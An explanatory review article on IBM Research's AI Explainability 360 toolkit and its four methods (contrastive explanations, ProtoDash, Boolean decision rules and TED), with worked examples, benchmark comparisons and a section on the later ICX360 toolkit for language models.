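# IBM Research's explainability methods: contrastive explanations, ProtoDash, Boolean rules and TED

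## The toolkit, the people it serves and how it was received

AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) is an open-source Python toolkit for explaining the decisions of machine-learning models. IBM Research released it in August 2019. It collects methods that had previously appeared mostly in research papers, including four that IBM researchers developed between 2017 and 2019: the Contrastive Explanations Method, ProtoDash, Boolean rules and TED.

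All four methods deal with classifiers. A classifier takes a list of features and assigns it to one of several classes. For example, it might take an applicant's credit history and return "will repay" or "will default". Many accurate classifiers, especially neural networks, use so many learned numbers that even their developers cannot tell why one applicant passed and another failed. This is a problem when the decision matters, because the applicant may want to contest it and the bank may have to justify it to a regulator.

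An explanation is local if it covers one prediction and global if it describes the model's behaviour as a whole. It is post-hoc if a separate method produces it after the model has been trained. The alternative is a directly interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, which is simple enough for a person to read and follow unaided. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. A directly interpretable model is always faithful because it is its own explanation. Post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, and can sound right while having little to do with how the model reached its decision.

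### One bank, several kinds of reader

Regulations began to require explanations before there was agreement on what an explanation is. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) attribute this lack of agreement to the variety of people who ask for explanations. A doctor weighing an AI diagnosis may want to see earlier patients with the same diagnosis, while a regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves. The twenty authors, all at IBM Research, call these types of recipient "personas" and designed the toolkit around them.

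The paper's example is a bank that decides on loans using a mixture of statistical models and business rules, and wants to keep this process largely as it is. A loan officer has to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant named Alice. ProtoDash would find similar people whom the bank also approved. If past officers had written down their reasons, TED could give the current officer a reason in the same terms. The bank has rejected another applicant, Bob, who wants to know why and what he could change before reapplying. The paper recommends contrastive explanations for him. A bank executive is less interested in individual applicants and wants assurance that the model relies on sensible factors in general. The paper's natural choice for the executive is ProfWeight, which uses a neural network's results to improve a simpler model, but it also suggests Boolean rules if the bank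 trained them on the existing model's predictions.

Two of these pairings don't fit the scenario well. TED trains a new model on decisions and reasons together, so the officer would be reading reasons from a different model than the one the bank wanted to keep. Rules that imitate an existing model are easy to read and describe their own predictions exactly, but they only approximate that model, so the bank would have to measure how well they match it.

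The toolkit offers a small decision tree to guide such choices. Its questions cover whether the person wants to understand the data or the model, whether they want an explanation of one decision or all of them, and whether the explanation should use features or sample cases. In practice, the authors expect a data scientist to answer on the recipient's behalf. The tree also has a branch for interactive explanations, which let a person ask follow-up questions, but in 2019 the toolkit had no methods for that branch. The authors did not try the scenario on real loan officers or applicants.

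### The HELOC data

The toolkit's web demo and credit tutorial use the HELOC dataset, about 10,000 applications for home-equity lines of credit (loans that homeowners draw against the value of their houses). In 2018, FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, released the data for a competition in explainable machine learning. The task is to predict whether an applicant will repay satisfactorily.

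The features are typical of a credit report. They include an external risk score, the age in months of the applicant's oldest account, the share of accounts with no late payments, the number of recent credit inquiries, and the "revolving burden", which compares card-type debt with its limits. One applicant in the demo, Robert, has a risk score of 78, 41 accounts with no late payment on any, and a revolving burden of 21. The demo shows the loan officer three past customers to compare with Robert, all of whom defaulted. On a scale from 0 to 1, James's similarity to Robert is 0.690, while the other two score 0.114 and 0.108, so James is in effect the only close comparison.

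Repayment is hard to predict from these features. In *AI Explainability 360*, a look back at the toolkit's first two years, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) report that the best model was about 74% accurate. Even with that model, about one explanation in four is for a mistaken prediction.

### The four methods side by side

The contrastive method comes from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), and the Boolean rules method comes from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). ProtoDash is the oldest of the four methods. Gurumoorthy and three co-authors described it in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), two years before the conference version. TED, short for "Teaching Explanations for Decisions", comes from *TED* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018).

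| Method | Question answered | What the user gets | Explains a model or replaces it | Venue and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | What was enough for this decision, and what would have changed it? | A minimal set of present features that yields the same class, and a minimal set of absent ones whose addition would change it | Explains | NeurIPS, 2018 |
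| ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy) | Which real cases resemble this one, or sum up the data? | A few data points, each with a weight | Explains, by way of the data | IEEE International Conference on Data Mining, 2019 |
| Boolean rules (Dash and colleagues) | Which short rule separates "yes" from "no"? | A list of AND-clauses joined by OR | Replaces; can also imitate an existing model | NeurIPS, 2018 |
| TED (Codella and colleagues) | Which reason would an expert give here? | A class together with a reason of the kind people supplied in training | Replaces | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2019 |

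The decision tree classifies ProtoDash as a local post-hoc explanation of a model, but the toolkit's code groups it with methods that explain datasets, next to a technique for finding structure in images. ProtoDash selects data points, and what users can learn from them about a model depends on how the search is set up.

### Ten methods and two scores

AIX360 had eight methods at release. Besides these four and ProfWeight, it offered weighted sums of rules, a contrastive method for complex images, and the image technique just mentioned. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) reported that there were ten by June 2020. The two additions, LIME and SHAP, are popular methods from outside IBM that score how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. All ten share a programming interface modelled on common Python machine-learning tools, and the package includes loaders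 for HELOC and other datasets.

It also contains two automatic scores for explanations. Faithfulness, the metric, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are the ones that move the classifier. The procedure replaces the most important feature's value with a neutral "base value", which the user has to supply, and records the probability that the classifier now gives to its original class. It then restores that feature and does the same with the next. At the end there are two lists, the importances θ and the probabilities p, and the score is

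φ = −ρ(θ, p),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. Removing an important feature should cut the probability sharply, so a good explanation scores close to 1.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns an applicant a 90% probability of default, and an explanation gives importance 0.6 to card debt, 0.3 to recent inquiries and 0.1 to the age of the accounts. Neutralising each feature in turn lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85 respectively. The correlation between the importance weights and these probabilities is about −0.997, so φ is about 0.997. If the explanation had assigned the three weights in reverse order, φ would have been about −0.95.

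Monotonicity instead starts with every feature at its base value and restores the true values of the features that favour the class, the least important first. The probability of the class should rise at each step.

The faithfulness and monotonicity scores both have obvious weaknesses on data like HELOC. The base value for a grey-scale image is a blank pixel, but it is much less clear what a "blank" credit history would be. Monotonicity also assumes that features are independent, and the number of accounts a person holds is closely tied to the number in good standing. Faithfulness has a related problem when two features carry the same information. Removing either one alone barely changes the classifier's output, so an explanation that correctly names both will score badly.

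Arya and colleagues (2019) call the two metrics proxies and human evaluation the gold standard. The metrics also apply only to local explanations in terms of features, and the contrastive method is the only one of the four that produces these. The toolkit attaches a number to each feature in ProtoDash's output, but that number measures how close a past case is to the present one on that feature, not how much the feature weighed in the decision.

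### Reception since 2019

The fullest account of the toolkit's uptake comes from its makers. Arya and colleagues reported that on 9 September 2021 AIX360 had 923 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub and 26,218 downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They also cite its adoption by LF AI, an independent foundation for open-source AI software that has since become LF AI & Data. The foundation announced in September 2020 that it had accepted AIX360 as an "incubation" project after IBM donated it (LF AI, 2020).

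The client cases in the same account are more informative, though it does not name the clients. The IT division of a large corporation had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors. Experts judged about 80% of the contrastive explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach similar to LIME. The corporation then built the method into its cloud-management platform. The account does not give the number of complaints or experts. The experts' ratings also reflect how the explanations read, not whether they were faithful to the model. The experts said that in most cases the method showed the mistake to be acceptable, which is reassuring only if the explanations were faithful.

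At a financial institution, a team that checks other people's models drew up four questions that any explanation should answer, such as whether similar inputs get the same decision. AIX360 had a method for each, but the authors concede that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, which weakens the match as evidence of demand. The most striking commercial result, a 1.3% rise in the number of usable wafers at a chip manufacturer, came from ProfWeight.

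IBM's comparison with rival toolkits also needs care, because IBM chose the columns and one of them, "persona-specific explanations", refers to what TED does. In the 2019 version, AIX360 has ticks in all six columns, and none of the eight other toolkits has more than three. An independent catalogue entry on Edwin Wenink's website, *AI Explainability 360*, calls the guidance material excellent and praises the way it makes people think about who an explanation is for. The entry describes the toolkit but does not test its output.

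Development has slowed. In 2021 the authors planned to release version 0.2.2 that December, with four new algorithms from outside researchers. The project's own list, Trusted-AI's *Releases*, goes from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, which included none of the four but added nine other methods, three of them for time series. Version 0.3.0 came out on 1 July 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *Trusted-AI / AIX360*, and is still the latest. Some work has continued since, with one more method added to the documentation in 2024. Late in 2026, SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* showed 1,810 stars, a last commit two months old and no new issues in the previous 30 days. Alibi, a comparable library, had about 3,000 stars. LF AI & Data's wiki page, *AI Explainability 360 Home*, still labels the project "incubation", its status when it joined the foundation.

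The four methods cannot all share one installation. According to PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, the contrastive explainers need Python 3.6, which lost official support in 2021, while ProtoDash, TED and Boolean rules need 3.10. According to the 2022 account, the toolkit is included in Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data platform, and is the foundation of a commercial explainability library.

### ICX360, the toolkit for language models

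In November 2025 IBM researchers released a second toolkit, *ICX360*, for large language models (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). It includes three methods, each of which traces a response back to parts of the prompt. MExGen adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text by altering passages of the input and measuring how much the output changes. It scores whole sentences first, then scores smaller pieces of some of them. Token Highlighter uses the model's gradients to score individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. CELL applies the earlier idea of contrastive explanation to language models.

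ICX360 keeps the older toolkit's division of the code between methods that only query a model and methods that need its internals. Its one metric, similar in spirit to faithfulness, measures how the output changes as the input is altered in order of supposed importance. The new toolkit drops monotonicity and all global or directly interpretable methods. Its three methods are all local and post-hoc, and it has no prototypes, rule sets or taught explanations. The omission of rule sets is easy to understand, since a few AND-clauses can stand in for a yes-or-no credit model but hardly for a system that writes prose. ICX360 also drops the personas. Wei and colleagues sort explanation methods by how much model access they need and the size of the text units involved, and don't consider who is asking for the explanation.

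CELL adapts the contrastive method, with substantial changes, to models that reply to prompts in text. In one example, the prompt asks for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles, and the model answers "Airline". CELL replaces "way to" with "price to", and the answer becomes "$1,099". A separate scorer checks whether the answer still follows from the original prompt, and its label changes from "neutral" to "contradiction". The search took ten calls to the model and needed only the text of the replies, whereas AIX360's contrastive explainer requires access to the classifier's internals. CELL returns a change to the prompt that would have altered the answer. Unlike the 2018 method, it does not also identify a part of the input that was enough by itself to produce the result.

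## Contrastive explanations: what is present and what is absent

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by what a patient lacks. Cough and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues based the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) on this practice. Given an input and its predicted class, CEM finds a pertinent positive, which is a minimal set of features present in the input that is enough by itself to yield the same class. It also finds a pertinent negative, which is a minimal set of absent features whose addition would change the class.

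### A worked example

Suppose a toy classifier scores two diseases from symptoms, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

flu = 2·cough + fever

pneumonia = 1 + cough + 3·chills

A patient has a cough, a fever and a headache, and flu scores 3 to pneumonia's 2. The pertinent positive is what remains after removing as many symptoms as possible while flu still scores higher. The headache can be removed because it affects neither score. Cough alone gives a tie at 2 to 2 and fever alone a tie at 1 to 1, so the pertinent positive is cough and fever together. The pertinent negative is chills, because adding them would put pneumonia ahead by 5 to 3.

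These answers depend on what counts as "absent". Suppose a clinic sees only people with coughs, so it treats a cough as normal. A cough with no other symptoms then gives a 2–2 tie, and adding fever is enough to change the result to flu. The pertinent positive shrinks to fever alone, even though the model and the patient have not changed.

A blank input causes a different problem. The toy model gives a person with no symptoms a score of 0 for flu and 1 for pneumonia, so it diagnoses pneumonia by default. The smallest sufficient set of symptoms is therefore empty for every patient it diagnoses with pneumonia. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, point out that this happens whenever the all-zero input gets the same class as the original. They suggest showing only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing some features to keep their values.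 A yes-no credit model always has this problem for one of its two classes, because it has to assign the blank application to one of them.

A pertinent positive is also sufficient only while everything else stays blank. Adding chills to cough and fever changes the diagnosis to pneumonia. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) studies a stricter kind of explanation, a rule that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take. Here that rule is "cough, fever and no chills". The paper proves that every such rule must mention at least one feature from each counterfactual, so this one must mention chills. The stricter guarantee takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features.

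### The two searches

Most real inputs have too many features for trial and error, so CEM searches numerically. Let x₀ be the input and δ the material that CEM adds to it. To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c·f⁻ + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂², with f⁻ = max(S − R, −κ).

Here S is the score of the original class and R is the highest score of any other class, both computed on x₀ + δ. For a pertinent positive, δ instead stands for the part of the input that remains after deletion. CEM then minimises

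c·f⁺ + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂², with f⁺ = max(R − S, −κ),

where S and R now come from δ alone.

The first term in each problem is a hinge loss. In the search for a pertinent negative, it falls as the rival class's score rises relative to the original class's, and stops falling once the rival leads by the margin κ. The weight c sets the term's importance relative to the others. The next two terms form the "elastic net": the sum of absolute values, ‖δ‖₁, pushes many entries to exactly zero, and the sum of squares, ‖δ‖₂², discourages large entries. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises unrealistic results. Without a good autoencoder, the user sets γ to zero, which removes this term.

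The toy example shows what these terms do when features can take fractional values. Pneumonia ties with flu when chills reaches one third. With κ = 0 the search stops there, while κ = 1 pushes chills to two thirds. For the pertinent positive, setting cough and fever to one half each is enough for a tie, and the squared term favours that even split. Artelt and Hammer saw similar shrinkage in their own version of the search and added a second step to undo it. Their first step finds a sparse input that keeps the class. The second holds the deleted features at zero and moves the others back towards their original values. For linear classifiers, both steps are linear programs with no weights to tune. They warn that CEM's results can be highly sensitive to the choice of weights.

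CEM solves its two problems with projected FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). Each iteration takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, then moves every entry of δ towards zero by β and sets the smallest ones to zero. A projection clips the result to the permitted range, so that an addition cannot turn into a deletion. The algorithm then carries part of the latest movement into the next iteration as momentum. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c, raising c tenfold after any run that found no solution. Among the candidates that achieved the required class, they kept the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty.

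### Relevance scores, attacks and counterfactuals

Unlike contrastive explanations, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) score features by how much they count for or against the prediction. LRP does this by passing a network's output back through its layers to give each input feature a share. The top-scoring features may not be enough to produce the class. A negative score marks something in the input that counts against the prediction, whereas a pertinent negative is something missing from the input whose absence supports the prediction. In the flu example, a score that multiplies each weight by the feature's value gives chills zero because the patient has none, even though chills is the one symptom whose presence would change the diagnosis.

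CEM's search method comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. An attack can add and delete at the same time, while CEM only adds for a pertinent negative and only deletes for a pertinent positive. A pertinent positive also preserves the class, which an attack tries to change. A pertinent negative is more like an attack, and when γ is zero it differs from an ordinary one only in being restricted to additions.

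Artelt and Hammer argue that a pertinent negative is simply a counterfactual explanation. If x′ = x₀ + δ, then the smallest δ that changes the class gives the nearest x′ in another class, and any counterfactual method can look for it. They are right, except that their version drops the rule that CEM may only add. Taking away both cough and fever also turns flu into pneumonia, by 1 to 0, which makes it a counterfactual but not a pertinent negative. The rule matters for the rejected loan applicant, to whom the toolkit's designers recommend this method. Paying off a debt lowers a number, so it counts as an "addition" only if someone has encoded the data that way.

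### The 2018 experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried CEM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.4% accurate. For a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal stroke at the top that would make it a 5. Another stroke turned a 4 into a 9. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to classify a digit as a 2. With it, the highlighted area included a thicker tail and more of the curve. They prefer the larger version because it is easier to interpret, but the smaller one is closer to "minimal" and shows how little of the digit is needed to classify it.

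The second experiment used a company's procurement invoices, which a network sorted into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts reviewed 45 of them, 15 from each class. For one low-risk invoice, CEM's pertinent positive was that the vendor was registered with the company and had a standard business identifier. The pertinent negative was a vendor country with a poor corruption rating. A medium-risk invoice could have moved to either low or high risk, and CEM selected high risk because it was closer. This explains the model's decision reasonably well but doesn't help a vendor who wants to reach low risk.

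The experts accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. LIME and LRP don't produce pertinent positives, so the authors substituted the features that those methods scored as positively relevant. The experts accepted 86.6% of these for LIME and 88.2% for LRP. On 45 invoices, CEM's lead is fewer than two invoices over LIME and less than one over LRP. No whole number of accepted invoices out of 45 gives 90.3%, since 40 would be 88.9% and 41 would be 91.1%. Averaging over several experts might, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of experts or the calculation.

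CEM's lead over LIME was much wider in the customer-complaints case that Arya and colleagues report. But the experts in that case judged only explanations of misclassified complaints, so it doesn't settle how the two methods compare on ordinary predictions.

The third experiment used brain scans from 147 people with autism and 146 without. The classifier was right about 61% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Among the ten people examined, the model classified five as autistic. In four of those five, the pertinent positives involved connections in the brain's visual network, though with a reported probability of just over 0.26. LRP picked out that network in only two. According to the paper, the pattern agrees with earlier research on autism. With a classifier this weak and a difference of two people, I would not read it as evidence about autism, or as much evidence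 that CEM beats LRP.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also fed the explanations back to the classifiers on all three datasets and found them "100% effective", meaning that every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. This is largely because the selection step discards any candidate that fails this test. The result shows that the search found a solution each time, but not whether the solutions were minimal or made sense.

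### Later benchmarks

Independent tests treat CEM as a counterfactual method, so they cover only its pertinent negatives. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods on tabular data, including Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes, and Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset. On both, CEM changed the predicted class every time and made the smallest total changes among the methods that treat features as independent.

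But those changes did not meet the definition of minimal. On the Adult dataset, with a neural network, CEM made an average of about four unnecessary feature changes per person. The benchmark could reverse these one at a time without losing the new class. DiCE, a rival method, averaged about 0.5. CEM also cannot hold features such as age, sex or race fixed.

The realism of CEM's counterfactuals is harder to judge. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured what share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours the model put in the same class. CEM scored 0.26 on Adult and 0.95 on the loan data, but the desired class makes up 24% of Adult and 93% of the loan data, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Adding a realism penalty based on a generative model lowered the Adult score to 0.12.

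Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, ran CEM through the CARLA library and got quite different results. CEM changed the fewest features of any method on all four of their datasets, but often failed to change the class.

| Comparison | Dataset | Class changed | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, neural network | Adult | 100% | 4.0 unnecessary changes |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, neural network | Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 5.5 unnecessary changes |
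| Markou and colleagues | Adult | 74% | 2.1 changed in total |
| Markou and colleagues | Law School | 85% | 2.7 changed in total |
| Markou and colleagues | Folktables | 55% | 0.55 changed in total |

The last row helps to explain the good sparsity scores. The average number of changes can fall below one only if some outputs changed nothing. These outputs fail as counterfactuals, but they lower the average.

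The success rates may differ for several reasons. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that methods which only penalize a failure to change the class, as CEM does, don't guarantee that it changes, because the search can settle for a change that is too small. CEM's selection step discards these failures, but anyone running a benchmark must still decide how to count people left without a counterfactual. The studies also prepared their data differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced every categorical feature to two values, while Markou and colleagues gave each category its own column, and CEM has no special handling for either. Definitions of success can differ as well. Pal and colleagues call a counterfactual valid only if it also respects limits on what a person can change, which CEM was not designed to enforce.

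Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, warn that differences in data splits, classifiers and metrics can be mistaken for differences between methods. Their library standardizes these choices for 14 methods, including CEM, but their main comparison of local methods omits CEM. CEM's success rates of 100% and 55% therefore apply only to the particular set-ups in which they were measured.

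### From pixels to attributes

In MNIST images, a black pixel means nothing is there, and a brighter one means something has been added. Colour photographs have no such blank value. Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested using the most common pixel value as the blank, but adding brightness to a dark object on a bright background can make the object disappear.

*Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) redefines addition in terms of attributes that people recognise, such as glasses or a smile. Its method, CEM-MAF, has a function for each attribute that returns a higher value when the attribute is more present. To find a pertinent negative, it searches the images that a generative model can produce. The objective penalises reducing any existing attribute, adding many new ones, and moving far from the original image. To find a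 pertinent positive, CEM-MAF keeps as few patches of the original image as it can while preserving the class, and penalises any attribute that appears as a side effect.

The researchers applied the method to celebrity faces, skin lesions and pictures of clothing. The faces came with labelled attributes. For the other two datasets, the researchers had a model learn factors of variation and picked out the ones a person could interpret. They also ran a study with 200 people and concluded that contrastive explanations were easier to understand than those of competing methods.

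An explanation now depends on the generator and the attribute functions as well as the classifier, and an error in any of them can mislead the reader. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), which tests CEM-MAF against a rival approach, reports that tuning CEM-MAF's settings takes elaborate experiments that require a lot of computation.

### From classes to replies

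A language model returns text instead of a class, so "the class changed" no longer defines a contrast. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace it with a score that the user chooses. For a prompt x₀, CELL looks for the edited prompt x that solves

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ.

Here f counts the edits, g scores how far the new reply departs from the old one, and δ is now the threshold for a sufficient contrast. One choice of g estimates whether the new reply contradicts the old one, and another estimates how much less helpful the new reply is.

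The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, m-CELL, splits the prompt into short pieces. It masks each piece in turn, has a second model fill the gap, and sends each edited prompt to the language model. If no reply passes the threshold, it keeps the best edit and repeats this with the remaining pieces. A prompt of n pieces can take n(n + 1)/2 calls, or 5,050 for 100 pieces.

CELL works within a fixed budget of calls. Each round starts from several edited prompts, some fresh edits of the original and others built on earlier attempts. CELL tries variations of each, keeps the best-scoring half, and uses more calls to test variations of those. It stops when a reply passes the threshold or the budget runs out. On news articles, CELL's number of calls levelled off as documents grew longer, while m-CELL became impractical.

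Researchers tested CELL and m-CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions, using two Llama 3.1 models. CELL found a less helpful reply for 88–95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58–79%, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. It was clearly better than m-CELL at finding contradictory replies, by up to 15 percentage points, but its edits were usually slightly larger.

They also compared CELL with asking a Llama model to edit the prompt to produce a contradiction. Replies to CELL's edited prompts contradicted the original reply 75–85% of the time, against 12–15% for Llama's edits. As with the "100% effective" result, much of this advantage is built into the comparison. CELL tries many edits and selects them with a contradiction score, while Llama gets one attempt. The test then measures contradiction with a classifier similar to the one CELL uses for its score. The comparison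 also varied the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, from 0.25 to 1.75. At the higher settings, a model may contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same, so the edits may not have caused some of the contradictions.

A language model judged whether the edited prompts stayed close in meaning to the originals. It preferred CELL's prompts in 51–61% of cases and those from the simple request in 36–48%. The researchers used an automated judge partly because human evaluation is expensive. In the usual human test for contrastive explanations, people use the explanation to predict the model's output. The researchers rejected this test because, they argued, people cannot predict a language model's reply.

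## Boolean rules: a short model in place of an opaque one

Contrastive explanations describe an opaque classifier's decisions one at a time, while Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG) trains a different classifier that is short enough to read in full. This classifier is a rule set, a list of AND-clauses joined by OR, that predicts "yes" when at least one clause holds. In an example from Dash and colleagues, an applicant is high-risk if they have fewer than 5 accounts, or if they have at least 7 accounts and more than $1,000 of debt.

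Each condition has to be true or false, so the method compares every number with a series of thresholds ("risk score at most 59", "risk score above 59") and turns every category into "is" and "is not" conditions.

### Accuracy within a complexity limit

Each clause adds one unit of complexity plus one for each of its conditions, so the example above has a complexity of (1 + 1) + (1 + 2) = 5. The user sets a limit C on total complexity, and BRCG looks for the rule set within that limit that has the lowest Hamming loss on the training data. A positive example that no clause covers adds one unit to the loss. A negative example adds one unit for every clause it satisfies, because correcting the prediction would mean removing all of those clauses. A negative example that satisfies three clauses therefore adds three units, even though it is only one wrong prediction.

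As an integer program, the problem is to

minimise Σ_{i∈P} ξᵢ + Σ_{i∈Z} Σ_{k∈Kᵢ} wₖ

subject to

ξᵢ + Σ_{k∈Kᵢ} wₖ ≥ 1 for every i in P,

Σₖ cₖwₖ ≤ C, and wₖ ∈ {0, 1}.

P is the set of positives, Z the set of negatives, and Kᵢ the set of clauses that example i satisfies. The variable wₖ is 1 if clause k is in the rule set, and cₖ is that clause's complexity. The variable ξᵢ is 1 if the rule set misses positive i.

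This is difficult because there is one w for every possible clause. AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial, which uses the HELOC data, turns the risk score alone into 20 true-or-false features. If all 23 HELOC features produced that many, there would be 460 true-or-false features, which could form about 16 million clauses with exactly three conditions and another 1.8 billion with exactly four.

### Adding clauses one at a time

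Column generation avoids listing all the clauses. It drops the requirement that each w be 0 or 1, which leaves a linear program, and solves that program with only a few clauses. The solver also returns a dual value for each constraint. The dual value μᵢ measures how much the loss would fall if positive example i no longer needed covering, and λ measures how much it would fall if the complexity limit were one unit higher.

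These prices show whether a clause outside the current program would help. A clause with complexity c has a reduced cost of

(negatives it covers) − (sum of μᵢ over the positives it covers) + λc.

Adding a clause with a negative reduced cost can lower the loss. Finding the clause with the lowest reduced cost is called the pricing problem. It is also an integer program, but it has one variable per feature and one per example instead of one per clause. The method adds the clause it finds, solves the linear program again, and repeats.

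With four positives, a complexity limit of 6 and no clauses yet, the loss is 4. Each positive has a dual value of 1, and λ is 0 because none of the allowed complexity has been used. A two-condition clause that covers three positives and one negative has a reduced cost of 1 − 3 = −2. Adding it cuts the loss to 2, made up of one missed positive and one false positive. The clause uses 3 of the 6 units, so λ stays at 0, and the missed positive still has a dual value of 1. A one-condition clause that covers only this positive has a reduced cost of −1. Adding it brings the complexity to 5 and the loss to 1.

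If the pricing problem now has no solution below zero and every w in the linear program's solution is 0 or 1, no rule set within the limit can do better. If some w are fractions, the linear program's value, rounded up, is still a lower bound on the loss, since the loss is always a whole number. The method then picks the best rule set it can form from the clauses it has generated. If the loss of that rule set equals the bound, the rule set is optimal. Otherwise, closing the gap may require branch-and-price, which repeats column generation throughout a search tree and takes far more computation.

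Even if the process stops early, it gives a lower bound on the loss. Every clause counts for at least 2 units toward the limit C, so a rule set can hold at most C/2 clauses. If L is the linear program's current value and z is the lowest reduced cost, the loss cannot be below L + (C/2)z, rounded up. With L = 2 and z = −1 in the example, the bound is −1, which is useless because a loss cannot be negative. With L = 1 and z = −0.1, the bound is 0.7, which rounds up to 1. A rule set with a loss of 1 would then be optimal, even though the search had not finished.

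### Where the guarantee ends

All of this depends on solving the pricing problem exactly. Dash and colleagues found this practical for datasets with up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred true-or-false features. For larger datasets, they set a time limit on each pricing problem, which was 45 seconds in their main comparison. The limit does little harm as long as the solver keeps finding useful clauses. If the solver runs out of time without finding one or proving that none exists, there is no valid lower bound, and the method switches to a faster heuristic that tries clauses of up to five conditions.

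For the largest datasets, the pricing problem is too big to use in full, so the method builds it from a random sample of examples and, if necessary, features. The final rule set may still be good, but nobody can say how far it is from the best one. HELOC, with about 10,000 applicants, is already too large for the authors to have expected a proof of optimality. Even a proof would show only that the rule set had the lowest Hamming loss on the training data for one choice of thresholds and one complexity limit, not that it would be the most accurate on new applicants.

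AIX360 does not provide such a proof, because it includes only a "light" version of BRCG. This version replaces the exact pricing problem with beam search, which builds clauses one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising partial clauses at each step, so it can discard the beginnings of a better clause. The light version also penalises complexity instead of capping it. In the toolkit's tutorial, it is 69.7% accurate on HELOC test data, compared with nearly 72% for the published method, whose rules are slightly more complex.

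### The test on 15 datasets

Dash and colleagues compared the full BRCG method with three other algorithms that trade accuracy against simplicity. They varied each algorithm's complexity setting and plotted its accuracy on held-out data. BRCG had the best trade-off throughout the range on 7 of the 15 datasets, and no other algorithm did so on more than two. It performed less well on the datasets with the most features, and sometimes when the rules had to be extremely short.

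In a second experiment, the researchers chose the complexity setting for accuracy alone and added RIPPER and random forests to the comparison. RIPPER is a well-established rule learner from 1995, and random forests combine the votes of many decision trees.

| Dataset | BRCG: accuracy (complexity) | RIPPER: accuracy (complexity) | Random forest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 85.3% (93) | 84.5% (177) | 86.6% |
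| Bank marketing | 90.0% (10) | 89.9% (56) | 88.7% |
| Adult | 83.5% (88) | 83.6% (133) | 84.7% |
| Pima | 74.1% (5) | 73.4% (17) | 76.1% |
| Heart | 78.9% (11) | 79.3% (16) | 82.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% (32) | 98.2% (33) | 98.8% |

BRCG and RIPPER had similar accuracy, with BRCG never more than one percentage point behind, and BRCG's rules were often much simpler. The tic-tac-toe task is a useful check on the method. It is to recognise boards on which X has won, and there are eight winning lines of three squares. BRCG's rule set had a complexity of 32, which is exactly the total for eight clauses with three conditions each (8 clauses plus 24 conditions), so BRCG appears to have recovered the rules of the game.

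A BRCG rule set can be simpler than RIPPER's and still be hard to read. A complexity of 93 is equivalent to about 23 clauses with three conditions each, which few people would read as a single explanation. Random forests were also more accurate than BRCG on 10 of the 15 datasets, by up to 3.6 points. Choosing the complexity limit is harder than the trade-off plots suggest. On the heart data, the best setting reached 81.3% accuracy, but the automatic procedure for choosing a setting reached only 78.9%.

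### The FICO competition

IBM's entry in FICO's 2018 competition won first prize with two rules of three conditions each. It predicts that an applicant will repay if either of these holds:

- at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 70, and a revolving burden of at most 63
- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 76, and a revolving burden of at most 78

Anyone can check the model's prediction by hand for one applicant in the toolkit's tutorial, who has 24 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of 65 and a revolving burden of 13. The applicant fails the second rule because of the number of accounts. They meet the first rule's account and debt conditions, but their risk score is five points too low, so the model predicts default.

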